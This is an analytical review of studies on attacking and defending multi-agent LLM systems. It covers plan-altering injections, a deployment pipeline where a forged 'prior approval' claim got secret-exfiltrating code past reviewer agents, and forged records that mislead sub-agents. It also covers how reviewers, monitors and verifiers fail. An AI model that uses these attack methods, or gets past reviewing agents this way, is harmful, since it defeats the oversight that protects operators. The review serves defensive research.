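The judge's job differed from the critic's. The judge saw only the goal and the plan and gave a number, while the critic also saw the executor's results and chose a label. Another of Wang's tests also suggests that the job matters. When models were asked to critique their own plans for agreement with the goal, the paper's table shows that Llama-3.3-70B caught 100%, 85%, 40% and 30% of the four kinds of attack, or 64% on average. It had caught none of them as the pipeline's critic. The table contradicts Wang's statement that self-critique caught nothing on the two blind-spot models. Mistral's results in the experiments by Bowers and colleagues also depended heavily on what it was instructed to look for.

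GPT-4o did badly in both roles, catching between 0% and 10% of each kind of attack when it critiqued its own plans. This is the strongest evidence for the blind spot, but GPT-4o may be just as poor at reviewing other models' plans. To show that it is especially poor at reviewing its own, Wang would have had to test it on altered plans from other models, and test other models on its plans, under the same conditions.

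### Two proposed defences

GoalAnchorCheck, the first of Wang's defences, uses the pipeline's own model to score how well each planned step matches the user's goal, and flags the plan if the average score is below 0.4. CrossAgentConsensus uses a model from another family to write a separate plan for the same goal, without the misleading content. It flags the original plan if the edit distance between the two plans, scaled as in StepShift, is above 0.4. The table gives the average share of attacked plans that each defence flagged.

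| Model | GoalAnchorCheck | CrossAgentConsensus | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 93% | 99% |
| Qwen-Plus | 73% | 76% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 71% | 79% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13% | 94% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

CrossAgentConsensus seems to do very well where the same-backbone check fails, but the last row shows why detection rates need to be read alongside false alarm rates. By Wang's measurements, the attacks never changed DeepSeek-R1's plans, yet CrossAgentConsensus flagged all of them. It would have flagged the identical clean plans too, so its false alarm rate on this model must be close to 100%. This could happen because two competent planners can divide up the same trip in quite different ways. Wang gives no false alarm rate for either defence on any model, and without one nobody can tell how much of the 94% for Llama-3.3-70B comes from detecting attacks.

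The defence also changes two things at once, because the second planner comes from another model family and never sees the misleading content. Wang credits the change of family. But StepShift already compares an attacked plan with a clean plan from the same model. Its averages were 0.73 under attack and 0.20 without for Llama-3.3-70B, and 0.54 and 0.23 for GPT-4o. For both models, the 0.4 threshold lies between the two averages. This suggests that a second plan from the same model, made without the misleading content, would have exposed many of these attacks, although averages aren't detection rates.

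Wang reports that the two defences together beat the older methods in 15 of 16 comparisons. Two of those older methods use the same backbone model as the pipeline. But the published figures show 11 wins, two ties and three losses, and four of the wins are on DeepSeek-R1, where there was nothing to detect.

### Evidence on mixing model families

*PlanFlip* did not test a critic from a different model family than the planner, which would have been the obvious test. Other studies address parts of the question more directly.

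Zhaohui Geoffrey Wang (not the researcher who wrote *PlanFlip*) used a verifier from a different model family in *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026). Three agents running on DeepSeek-V3 looked for security flaws in short C and C++ functions, and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, checked their reports against the code. The three agents wrongly flagged 119 of 130 harmless functions. The verifier cut that to 78 without rejecting any correct report on the 132 functions that had flaws.

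Zhaohui Geoffrey Wang credits the verifier's different model family with catching inconsistencies that the same model would have missed. No run used a DeepSeek verifier, so the improvement may come from having a second check of any kind. Part of the improvement also reversed false alarms that the panel had added, since a single DeepSeek agent flagged only about 106 of the harmless functions. For security, the relevant error is a missed flaw, but the agents had missed none before the verifier was added, so the experiment couldn't show whether a second family reduces misses. It also didn't test the system under attack.

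Another experiment does include an attacker. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) tests a system in which a manager agent gives a subtask to ten agents and combines their answers. The attacker controls two of the ten and refines their answers against a simulated copy of the system. The attack success rate fell as the researchers increased the number of backbone models in the pool from two to eight. They attribute this to greater diversity. Plausibly, the attacker, who couldn't see the honest agents' answers in this test, found varied answers harder to simulate. The larger pools might also have lowered the rate by including better models.

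This is evidence that diversity can help under attack, but it concerns workers whose answers the manager combines, so eight honest agents can outweigh two dishonest ones. A lone critic's judgment isn't combined with any others, so the review fails if it misses a bad plan. Wang and colleagues also tested only systems with at least two backbones, so their results don't cover the single-backbone system that *PlanFlip* warns against.

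Studies of ordinary mistakes give some idea of how independent a critic from a different model family would be. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that two models agree more often on wrong answers if they share a developer, a base architecture or a similar size. On the larger of its two leaderboards, with 349 models, sharing an architecture was associated with an agreement rate about 8 percentage points higher. This supports mixing families, but unrelated models also agree a lot, and more accurate models make more similar mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models picked among the wrong ones at random, the figure would be 33%. Mixing families may help least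 among the strongest models, which most developers would like to use.

Some attacks carry over between models much more often than others. In *It's a TRAP!*, injections that had hijacked GPT-5 also hijacked other models on 82.5% of the same tasks on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that had hijacked DeepSeek-R1. An attack that beats a robust model tends to beat weaker ones too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports near-identical attacks from a large public competition that worked across several model families, and suggests that the cause may be a weakness in how developers train models to follow instructions. Even the techniques that transferred best did so only about 30% of the time.

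*CounterSteer* (2026) reports success rates from 4.5% (4 of 88) to 38.9% (14 of 36) for attacks optimised against another model, depending on the defence the attacks had faced. A different backbone therefore seems to offer decent protection against an attack tuned to one model and much less against a general one. All these rates are for models that read the malicious content directly, and a critic that sees only the resulting plan may behave differently.

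Using a reviewer from a different model family can also make review worse. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their own and one another's solutions to hard mathematics problems. Gemini was worst at spotting errors in its own solutions, as the blind-spot theory predicts. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions rather than its own. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest verifier, couldn't identify the errors in the stronger models' work. In that test, replacing a strong model's self-check with a check by a weaker model from another company would have made review worse. In the two-factor formula, a less capable reviewer can raise the second factor even when its mistakes are more independent of the planner's.

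*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) separates checks by the same model, by another model of the same family and by a model of a different family, but it involves no attacker. A security study could settle whether sharing the planner's model makes a critic less effective by adding attacks to these three conditions, keeping the critic's instructions and information fixed and choosing models of similar ability. It would count how often the attacker's goal reached an approved plan and how often the critic blocked clean plans.

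Until someone does this, using a critic from another model family is a sensible precaution supported by some indirect evidence. It is too strong to call it a prerequisite, because Qwen-Plus often objected to altered plans from a planner that also ran on Qwen-Plus. Model diversity isn't sufficient either, since a software deployment pipeline that mixed models from several vendors still failed under attack. A developer would probably do better to start with the critic's instructions, because changing the question put to Llama-3.3-70B raised the share of attacks it caught from zero to 64%.

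## Three reviewers in a row in a software deployment pipeline

Sidot (2026), in *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act*, ran an experiment called RELAY-1 on a software deployment pipeline that already mixed model families, with five agents on five models from three providers. A triage agent (GPT-4o-mini) reads a request from outside the company, and a developer agent (Mistral Small) writes the code. Three agents then check the code in turn: a security scanner (Claude Haiku 4.5), a senior reviewer (GPT-4o) and an approver (Mistral Large), the only agent that can release it. Sidot was testing a chief technology officer's belief about such pipelines that "even if one is compromised, the others will verify."

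The attacker controls only the text of one request. The attack succeeds if the released code would send the system's secrets to an outside address. Sidot used synthetic data and a simulated release, so the runs put no real secrets at risk. In 40 of the 280 runs, Sidot only tried to make the triage agent reveal its instructions, and the agent never did.

Sidot works for Senthex, which sells security for AI agents, and recommends a control that tracks where a request came from. RELAY-1 didn't include such a control, so it provides no evidence that one would work. It also covers only one scenario, and each role kept the same model throughout. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models might do better.

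### What the reviewers stopped

Sidot used a plain version of the request and a tailored one, and removed the scanner in some of the tailored runs. The last two rows differ in what Sidot told the remaining reviewers about one another.

| Request | Scanner | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | present | 5% (2 of 40) |
| Tailored | present | 10% (4 of 40) |
| Tailored | removed; each reviewer told it was the only control | 35% (7 of 20) |
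| Tailored | removed; each reviewer told it was one of several | 55% (11 of 20) |

The tailored request succeeded in 4 of 40 runs with the scanner and in 18 of 40 after it was removed. If the scanner made no difference, a gap this large would turn up in only about one in a thousand experiments (p ≈ 0.001), so the scanner clearly helped. With the scanner removed, the senior reviewer and the approver were still in place, but the attack got past both in nearly half the runs.

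With the tailored request, reviewers deferred to an unsupported claim of prior approval. Sidot calls this the paper's core result, and the reviewers cited the claim in their notes. The success rates add little support, because a difference at least as large as 2 of 40 against 4 of 40 would arise about two times in three if there were no real effect. The scanner's decisions give somewhat stronger support. It blocked 42 of 119 runs (35%) with the plain request and only about a fifth with the tailored one, though that difference has a p-value of about 0.1.

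Mixing providers didn't prevent this, since reviewers on different models can all read the same claim. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) found a similar problem in panels of six reviewers. A misleading message from a supposed peer raised the average reviewer's false alarm rate from 56.5% to 87.5%, and the majority vote then flagged every harmless item. This shows why a vote among different models can fail when they all start from the same bad information, but the effect was mostly on false alarms, so it's only indirect evidence about approving attacks.

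The scanner's blocks seem to explain only part of the drop in ASR. Blocking a fifth of the tailored runs could lower the ASR from 45% to 25% at best, but the measured rate was 10%. The rest of the drop could be luck, or the developer agent may have responded to comments that didn't result in a block. Sidot also limited the number of turns to seven, and an extra reviewer uses up turns, so some runs may have ended before anything was released.

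Sidot never removed the senior reviewer or the approver, so their contributions are harder to judge. With the plain request, the senior reviewer blocked 10–15% of the time and the approver 3–7%, both far less than the scanner. The three reviewers differed in model, job and position in the pipeline, and any of these could explain the difference in blocking rates.

A reviewer's position in the pipeline may matter a good deal. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), an auditor at the end of a chain of agents almost never made an allegation unless an earlier agent had. It named a culprit in 62.6% of harmless cases that followed a false alarm, but in only 40.4% of cases with a real defect. If the later reviewers in RELAY-1 behaved this way, they would have taken the lack of an alert from the scanner to mean that there was nothing to find. Three reviewers would then give much less protection than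 three independent reviews of the code.

### Telling a reviewer that others also check

In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané showed that people are less likely to act in an emergency when others are present, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. A reviewer in a pipeline might similarly check less carefully if it expects the others to catch whatever it misses.

Sidot tested this by changing one statement in each reviewer's instructions. In half the runs, every reviewer was told that it was the only security control, and in the other half that it was one of several. The pipeline was the same in both halves, and the instructions didn't encourage the reviewers to be careful or careless. Sidot counted how often each reviewer flagged the code or requested changes. The figures are for the plain request.

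| Reviewer | Blocked when told it was the only control | Blocked when told it was one of several | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 41% (24 of 59) | 30% (18 of 60) | 0.25 |
| Senior reviewer | 15% | 10% | 0.72 |
| Approver | 7% | 3% | 0.58 |

All three reviewers blocked less when they believed that others were checking, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Sidot describes the effect as weak and says that this distinguishes agents from humans. The data don't support that conclusion, because the scanner's difference of 11 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to +28. The scanner might have become anything from slightly more careful to much less careful.

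With 60 runs per condition, an experiment would detect a true difference of 11 points only about a quarter of the time. Sidot estimates that detecting it reliably would take about 300. The estimates also changed a lot as the data came in. When the scanner was told it was one of several, its blocking rate was 20% after the first 20 runs and 30% after 60. Even 300 runs would show only how these models respond to one request, because every run repeats the same attack.

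An effect of this size would matter if it were real. If the rates in the table were exact and each applied to code that the earlier reviewers passed, the chance of getting past all three reviewers would rise from 0.59 × 0.85 × 0.93 ≈ 0.47 to 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.97 ≈ 0.61.

The ASR was much lower than either product, at 4 of 60 (about 7%) in both conditions. When told that they were among several, the three reviewers together blocked at most 30 + 10 + 3 = 43% of runs, so at least 57% of runs passed all three, yet the attack failed in most of those. Sidot reports that the developer agent sometimes removed the secrets from the code itself, which probably accounts for much of the gap. This also makes the blocking rates harder to interpret, because a reviewer that passes code the developer has already made harmless hasn't missed anything. Some of the tailored changes that the scanner passed (about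 80%, Sidot's headline figure) may likewise have been harmless.

Telling a model what other agents think can have a much larger effect than telling it only that they exist. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, told models that simulated peers had agreed on a wrong answer. With two such peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of tasks fell from 100% to 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never conformed on any of the three sets. Shehata and Li treat conformity and diffusion of responsibility as inseparable in their experiment. Sidot's test separates the two better, because the reviewers were told only that others existed, not what they thought.

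### Asking the scanner to explain itself

In a further test, Sidot asked the scanner to explain its assessment. This request raised its blocking rate from 20% to 44% when it had been told it was the only control, but didn't change the rate when it had been told it was one of several. Sidot takes this mainly as a warning about measurement, since asking a reviewer what it checked can change what it does.

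The evidence for adding the same question to every reviewer's instructions is thin. The total number of runs implies about 20 in each group, and at that size a jump from 20% to 44% has a p-value of roughly 0.17. The 20% starting point is also odd, because with the plain request the scanner blocked 41% of the time when told it was the only control. The explanation test may have used the tailored request instead, but Sidot doesn't say.

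The bigger gap is that RELAY-1 had no harmless requests. A scanner that objects twice as often may be better at recognising attacks, or it may object to more of everything. Studies of ordinary code review suggest that the second possibility is serious. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models correct and buggy versions of short programs. On one set of exercises, asking GPT-4o for an explanation cut the share of buggy programs it accepted from 2.4% to zero, but raised the share of correct programs it rejected from 26% to 59%. Mistral Small, by contrast, accepted more buggy programs on the same exercises when asked for an explanation.

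Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models and found a smaller effect. False rejections rose from 10.6% with a bare verdict to 14.0% with an explanation, and to 16.0% when the reviewer also had to propose a fix. The share of buggy programs accepted changed little, from 1.0% with a bare verdict to 0.8% with an explanation and a fix. Farrag also found that many of the programs labeled correct were defective, so some of the "false" rejections were right. With corrected labels, the false rejection rate was 3.7% for a bare verdict and 5.9% for an explanation with a fix.

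These reviewers already missed almost nothing, so explanations could not help much. The scanner in RELAY-1 blocked far less, so an explanation could plausibly help more there. Finding out would require running the same test with harmless requests mixed in.

What a reviewer has to write down probably matters too. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) required reviewers to copy one more relevant figure into their reports. One model then found the best answer less often, and another found it more often but broke the rules more. In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), models checking code for security flaws ignored evidence that contradicted a note they had been given, unless asked to check it. A separate model call that compared each claim with the code worked better. A reviewer can repeat an unsupported claim in a fluent explanation, so asking for an explanation isn't the same as asking the reviewer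 to verify the claim.

### When no agent is responsible for the whole

Diffusion of responsibility looks much more important in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). The paper follows up a finding from *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and tries to explain why a team can behave less safely than one agent running on the same model. There was no attacker, and all the agents cooperated and ran on Claude models.

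In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to at most $1,000. These goals were incompatible because treatment cost $4,000 and more than a quarter of the test patients had sepsis. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught. In a second task, a news recommender had to attract views without spreading misinformation, but the most popular articles were mostly misinformation.

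The team had a project manager and eight coders, each responsible for one part of the program. On the sepsis task, the team's safety score was 59 percentage points below the single agent's with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 35 points below with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. With two weaker models, the gap was 5 points or less. On the recommender, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

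Srinivasan and colleagues then added review by dedicated reviewers, by other coders, or by the manager. A coder couldn't finish its part until the reviewer approved it. They also tried each arrangement with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of the six versions reliably closed the gap. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the system's safety didn't close it on the sepsis task either.

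Giving the job to one agent worked better. One coder became the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any file. In another version, the manager wrote a safety specification and gave it to all the coders before they started. The table shows the average percentage-point gain in safety score over the ordinary team.

| Change | Sepsis task | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
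| Single agent in place of the team | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The combination was the most reliable, and each part alone gave uneven results. The safety lead had very little effect on the recommender. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, since a program that treats every patient for sepsis will catch every case. Srinivasan and colleagues think the specification worked by making the coders more cautious, and the same caution in a security reviewer could mean more false alarms.

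To look for the cause, the researchers had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between the team and the single agent on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the recommender. So diffusion of responsibility is a good explanation only for the sepsis task. Even the 84% isn't proof of cause, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them. They also left the teams with reviewers out of this analysis, so it can't explain why review failed.

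### Whether the two results conflict

Both results could be true, because the two studies measured different things. In RELAY-1, every reviewer had the code and instructions to check it, and Sidot changed only what the reviewer believed about the others. In the ordinary team on the sepsis task, no agent had the job of checking the finished program, and the harm became visible only when someone ran the whole program. An agent could do its own part well and never see the problem. A reviewer might do its assigned check the same way whether or not it believes there are other reviewers, and still leave alone a problem that nobody assigned to it. RELAY-1 was also too small to rule out a substantial bystander effect.

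A named safety lead would help a pipeline under attack most if harmful code could get through because each agent checked only its own part. In RELAY-1, however, the tailored request worked on reviewers that were already looking at the code, and the scanner blocked only 41% of the plain requests even when Sidot told it that it was the only control. A safety lead that believed the same claim of prior approval could also let the attack through, and its permission to change any file would make it a more valuable target than an ordinary reviewer.

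## Delegation to weaker agents, and verifiers that see the source

The reviewers in RELAY-1 could see the code. An orchestrator that delegates reading to a sub-agent sees only the sub-agent's report, so when it decides whether to rely on that report, it acts as a reviewer that can't see the source. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, measured the effect of this delegation when one of the files is forged. They tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and concluded that a multi-agent system is only as safe as its weakest agent. Their results fit a narrower claim better, that a system is about as hard to fool as the agent that reads the evidence.

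### A forged record among genuine ones

Each task consists of a short fictional passage and a question with two possible answers, such as which of two people designed a treaty. The passage is stored as a genuine record among other files, and the attacker adds a forged record that supports the wrong answer. The genuine record stays in place, so a careful reader can still get the answer right. Most forgeries also have two warning signs. They are dated earlier than the record they claim to correct, and they lack a registration line that every genuine record has. All 180 facts are invented, so no model can know the answers from its training.

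An agent commits a "harmful revision" if it answers a question correctly without interference but gives the attacker's answer after receiving the forged record. The measure therefore leaves out questions the agent would have got wrong anyway.

Wang and Mannby compared an orchestrator that searches the files itself with one that sends a sub-agent to search them. In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Opus 5 and the sub-agent was the smaller Haiku 4.5. In Codex, the orchestrator was GPT-5.6-sol and the sub-agent was the cheaper GPT-5.6-terra. A third system, a reference harness of about 200 lines, let them control details that are fixed in the two products.

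The experiment forced delegation without changing the code of Claude Code or Codex. The orchestrator had its file tools removed in Claude Code and was instructed to use the sub-agent in Codex. In ordinary use, an orchestrator could open the file itself if the sub-agent's report looked odd, and the experiment doesn't show how often it would.

Three controls test other explanations. In the first, with no forgery in the store, delegation caused no errors on the 180 facts in either product, so the handoff alone doesn't introduce errors into the answer. The second uses the same model as orchestrator and sub-agent, to separate the effect of delegating from that of a weaker reader. The third, the matched brief, gives the sub-agent the lone reader's exact question, because an orchestrator writes its own instructions and tends to ask for a summary, while the lone reader has to choose between two answers.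 The matched brief was possible only in the reference harness, and the paper reports no separate figures for it, so the wording may still explain part of the effect.

### When delegation made a difference

The table gives the number of harmful revisions. A dash means that the researchers didn't run that condition.

| Harness | Forgery | Orchestrator alone | Weaker model alone | Through weaker sub-agent | Through same-model sub-agent |
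|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Correction notice | 31/180 | – | 128/180 | – |
| Claude Code | Correction notice without the warning signs | 175/180 | – | 173/180 | – |
| Claude Code | Expert's note | 1/180 | 22/180 | 20/180 | 0/180 |
| Claude Code | Several forgeries combined | 1/180 | 136/180 | 75/180 | 0/180 |
| Codex | Correction notice | 172/180 | – | 180/180 | – |
| Codex | Correction notice without the warning signs | 180/180 | – | 180/180 | – |
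| Codex | Expert's note | 0/180 | 58/180 | 44/180 | 1/180 |
| Codex | Several forgeries combined | 99/180 | – | 122/180 | – |
| Codex | Repeated claim | 0/180 | – | 0/180 | – |
| Reference | Several forgeries combined | 27/180 | – | 149/180 | – |
| Reference | Repeated claim | 0/540 | – | 553/900 | 11/540 |

In Claude Code, the combined forgeries misled Opus 5 once in 180 runs when it read the files itself and 75 times when it relied on a Haiku 4.5 sub-agent. They never misled it when the sub-agent was also Opus 5, so the cause seems to be the weaker reader rather than delegation itself. The same pattern appeared with the expert's note in both products.

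Across every condition in Wang and Mannby's table, the orchestrators alone were misled in 686 of 2,340 trials, or 29%. The rate was 17% without the forgeries that had no warning signs, which a reader had little chance of detecting. Wang and Mannby write that the orchestrators alone made only two harmful revisions in 1,080 trials, but this counts only the conditions where they did well. GPT-5.6-sol believed the ordinary correction notice in 172 of 180 trials, even though the notice contained warning signs.

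Delegation added few errors where the orchestrator already failed alone. It raised the count from 172 to 180 for that notice and made no real difference when the warning signs were missing. Where the orchestrator failed less often, the effect varied. Delegation added 23 errors to the 99 that Codex already made on the combined forgeries, but 97 to the 31 that Claude Code made on the correction notice. So delegation can also add errors on forgeries that the orchestrator sometimes misses by itself, but only when the sub-agent is less careful than the orchestrator.

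Explicit instructions to AI readers failed in every harness where the researchers tried them. The forgeries that worked contained no requests and just looked like records.

Wang and Mannby also conclude that which forgeries work depends on the harness, because repetition never fooled Codex but often worked in the reference harness. But the reference harness used sub-agents such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, which are years older than GPT-5.6-terra, and the age gap alone could explain the difference.

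### Why the orchestrator was a poor reviewer

Claude Code records what the sub-agent sends back, so Wang and Mannby could check whether the reports mentioned the forgery's suspicious origin. When Opus 5 opened the combined forgeries itself, it mentioned the origin in all 180 runs. Haiku 4.5's reports mentioned it in only 96, so in the rest the orchestrator didn't receive that warning.

But keeping the warning wasn't enough either. Of the 96 reports that mentioned it, 21 still ended in a harmful revision, compared with 54 of the 84 that left it out. Even if Opus 5 had acted on every warning it received, errors would have fallen only from 75 to 54, or 30% of runs.

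These figures can't establish that the missing warning caused the errors. A sub-agent that notices something suspicious is also more likely to report the right answer, which would help the orchestrator whether or not the report included the warning. The results for the expert's note are consistent with this explanation. Haiku 4.5 left the warning out of 125 of 180 reports, but only 16 of those led to a harmful revision, compared with 4 of the 55 that included it. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.32). Most of the 125 reports presumably gave the right answer anyway.

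Whether a model accepts a report also depends on how the report arrives. In a simulated test by Wang and Mannby, models accepted a false report in 102 of 120 trials (85%) when it came as the result of a tool call to a sub-agent, but in 18 of 39 (46%) when the same text came as a message from a peer. Sub-agents normally report through tool calls, so orchestrators receive their work in the form that models accepted more often.

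The researchers suggest that delegation also reduces checking. With the combined forgeries, the Claude Code orchestrator averaged 6.3 rounds of tool calls when it read the files and 3.2 when it delegated. They rightly call this a hypothesis, since part of the drop occurs because an orchestrator without file tools has fewer calls to make. They haven't tested it, which would require keeping the delegation and either forcing or forbidding one look at the original record.

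### Whether the weakest agent sets the limit

For the expert's note, the system's error count was close to that of the weaker model alone (20 against 22 in Claude Code, and 44 against 58 in Codex). For the combined forgeries, the system with Opus 5 in charge was misled 75 times, far more than Opus 5 alone but far fewer than the 136 times for Haiku 4.5 alone.

The facts that Haiku 4.5 got wrong alone also did not predict which facts the system would get wrong. With the combined forgeries, the system failed on 57 of the 136 facts that Haiku 4.5 had got wrong alone (42%) and on 18 of the 44 that it had got right (41%). Some of this mismatch is noise, since repeated measurements of the same fact disagreed 13% of the time. Haiku 4.5 also had a different task as a sub-agent, usually summarising the files rather than choosing an answer. Testing the weakest model alone gives only a rough idea of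 how the whole system will do.

Wang and Mannby report that errors in the reference harness rose steadily as the sub-agent got weaker. The sub-agent gpt-oss-20b made the most errors, with 148 harmful revisions out of 180, followed by GPT-3.5 Turbo with 118. But gpt-oss-20b is the more capable of the two by most measures, so "weaker" here can't simply mean less capable overall.

Another of their tests reverses the order. They showed 18 models a forged document in a simulated setting, and it misled Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol every time but Llama-3.3-70B only 5% of the time. A bare assertion from another agent never misled Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6-sol, but it misled GPT-3.5 Turbo 58% of the time. Strong models seem to give documents a lot of weight and unsupported claims very little, which is usually sensible but occasionally leads to serious failures. The agent most vulnerable to one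 kind of attack can therefore be the least vulnerable to another.

The clearest evidence against a general weakest-agent rule comes from *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026), in which systems containing weak agents did as well as the strong model that read the sources for them. *LaunderBench* gave models sets of web-style pages that all repeated one fictional claim from a single weak source, such as an anonymous forum post, and counted how often the models called the claim established. Four cheap or older models did so in 62% to 96% of cases when they read the pages themselves. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the pages and passed on a briefing with a label stating how well supported the claim was. Working only from that briefing, the four models called none of 400 weak claims established and accepted all 384 well-supported ones.

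When Jiao and colleagues used a poor labeller instead, the same models followed the wrong label in 159 of 164 cases. The labeller thus becomes the agent an attacker most needs to fool, but the researchers didn't test attacks that try to fool it.

Haiku 4.5 would be a risky choice for that job. When every page in the test used the same neutral style, it accepted 75 of 100 claims that had two independent sources and 68 of 100 that had only one. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 50 of the first group and none of the second. An attacker who plants the same claim in several files would be relying on this inability to tell repetition from confirmation.

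### Letting the verifier see the source

Wang and Mannby next tested an aggregator, an agent that turns other agents' reports into a final answer. An attacker argued with a worker until the worker accepted the wrong answer. The worker then reported to the aggregator, which saw neither the argument nor the original passage. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 5, served as the aggregator. Of the 757 times the worker had been misled, the aggregator repeated the error 751 times. With an honest worker, the aggregator made no errors in 780 trials.

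The 751 errors are weak evidence about the aggregators' judgement. The facts were fictional and the report was the only information available, so even an agent with excellent judgement would have repeated it. The errors do illustrate why a strong reviewer can't compensate for missing evidence.

The researchers then added a grounded verifier, one that must consult or quote the original source. This verifier gave the passage to the aggregator. The workers were misled as often as before, but the aggregators made no errors in 780 trials, so the true error rate is probably below 0.5%.

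In a related experiment with 13 models, an attacker posing as an expert persuaded GPT-4o-mini in 177 of 180 trials when the source passage was hidden and in none when it was visible. With the passage visible, 12 of the 13 models made no errors, while GPT-3.5 Turbo made 90.

In both of these tests, however, the passage was genuine and the attacker couldn't alter it. A verifier that goes back to a shared file store may find the forged record next to the real one, as GPT-5.6-sol did when it accepted the correction notice 172 times. Access to the source protects a verifier only if it can tell which source to trust, which is a reason to get the original from somewhere the attacker can't write to, such as a signed archive. Some designs instead withhold the source from the reviewer so that planted text can't reach it.

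A reviewer can reach the wrong conclusion even when the source material is genuine. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), groups of agents drew on a shared feed of true items that suggested a false connection. Agents accepted that connection more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge that could read the original material reviewed their conclusions. The judge needed to notice that the items didn't support the connection, which is harder than finding a fact in a passage.

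Models may also fail to use relevant evidence that they have. When Jiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini an explicit map of which page cited which, it still called the claim established in 22 of 30 cases. When they gave it the conclusion that the source was weak, it called the claim established in none of the cases.

### Evidence or suspicion

Wang and Mannby compared the grounded verifier with a sceptical one in a real harness. The grounded verifier required the sub-agent to quote the original record. They told the sceptical verifier only that the file store might be unreliable.

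| Condition | Harmful revisions |
|---|---|
| No verifier | 15/40 |
| Grounded verifier | 3/40 |
| Sceptical verifier | 1/40 |
| Orchestrator told to read the record itself | 0/40 |

Each verifier clearly beat having none (p = 0.0018 and p = 0.0005). Wang and Mannby infer that grounding isn't what makes the verifier effective and that "suspicion alone suffices" in this setting. The second claim fairly describes the result, but the first goes too far. The difference between 3 and 1 errors is well within chance (p = 0.63), and with 40 runs each, the sceptical verifier's true error rate could be anywhere from about 18 percentage points lower than the grounded one's to about 6 points higher. The paper also doesn't say whether the sceptical verifier could look at the records. If it could, suspicion may have worked by leading it to check them.

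The simulated version of this comparison is also hard to interpret. A verifier that quoted the source stopped the attack completely on three models, and one that only asserted the correct answer did about as well on two of them. But the second verifier already had the correct answer, and a reviewer under attack may not have it.

The greater problem is that the genuine record was always right and the challenge to it was always forged, so a verifier that rejected every correction would have scored perfectly. Real archives contain legitimate corrections, but Wang and Mannby report no test of either verifier on a store with one, so the false alarm rates are unknown.

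In product recommendation, telling models to be suspicious made them easier to fool on average. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, asked twelve models to recommend products from real search results in which a fake brand had replaced a real one on the top three of ten pages. The models recommended the fake brand in 43% of cases on average. Telling them to be cautious about unfamiliar brands and to look for agreement between sources raised that rate by 10.5 percentage points. The rate rose by an average of 24 points for the six closed models, including 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and fell by about 3 points for the six open-weight models.

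Luo and Chen think the warning backfired because it made models dwell on a brand they would otherwise have passed over. The other half of the instruction may also have contributed. Three pages agreed on the fake brand, so a model that took agreement as a sign of reliability had a reason to trust it. If so, the problem was less the models' suspicion than the poor test they applied. A more useful instruction would warn the verifier that several copies of a claim may come from one source.

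A stricter filter in the same study accepted a brand only if at least four of the ten pages mentioned it, which removed 90% of the fake recommendations but also 63% of the legitimate ones. Orchestrators can also distrust a correct report when there is no attack. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of search agents, quotes an orchestrator that dismissed a sub-agent's correct publication date for the novel *A Gathering of Shadows*, 2016, in favor of the date it recalled, 2022.

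A better experiment would vary access to the source and the warning independently, and would mix genuine corrections with forged ones. Until then, it seems reasonable to give verifiers both the source and the warning. The warning adds almost no overhead, and a verifier that has the source can check whether its suspicion was justified.

### Reports that keep their evidence

Orchestrators delegate to avoid reading everything, so having them reread every file would defeat the purpose. The alternative is to improve what the sub-agent sends back. Jiao and colleagues found that a model's judgement of a source can be lost when it summarises the source. Asked directly, GPT-4o recognised 97 of 100 weak or circular sources. When it had to answer from its own written summary of the same pages, 76 of 100 answers called the claim established. Attaching its original label to the summary cut that number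 to 3.

The label is only as reliable as the model that assigns it. GPT-4o-mini recognised only 23 of the 100 weak sources, and with its own label attached it still went wrong 73 times. Requiring the summary to explain in prose how the claim was grounded, with Opus 4.8 writing, also stopped all 400 weak claims. However, only 344 of the 384 well-supported claims got through, because the prose introduced new doubts. A fixed English sentence worked as well as a machine-readable field, so the benefit came from passing on the verdict unchanged.

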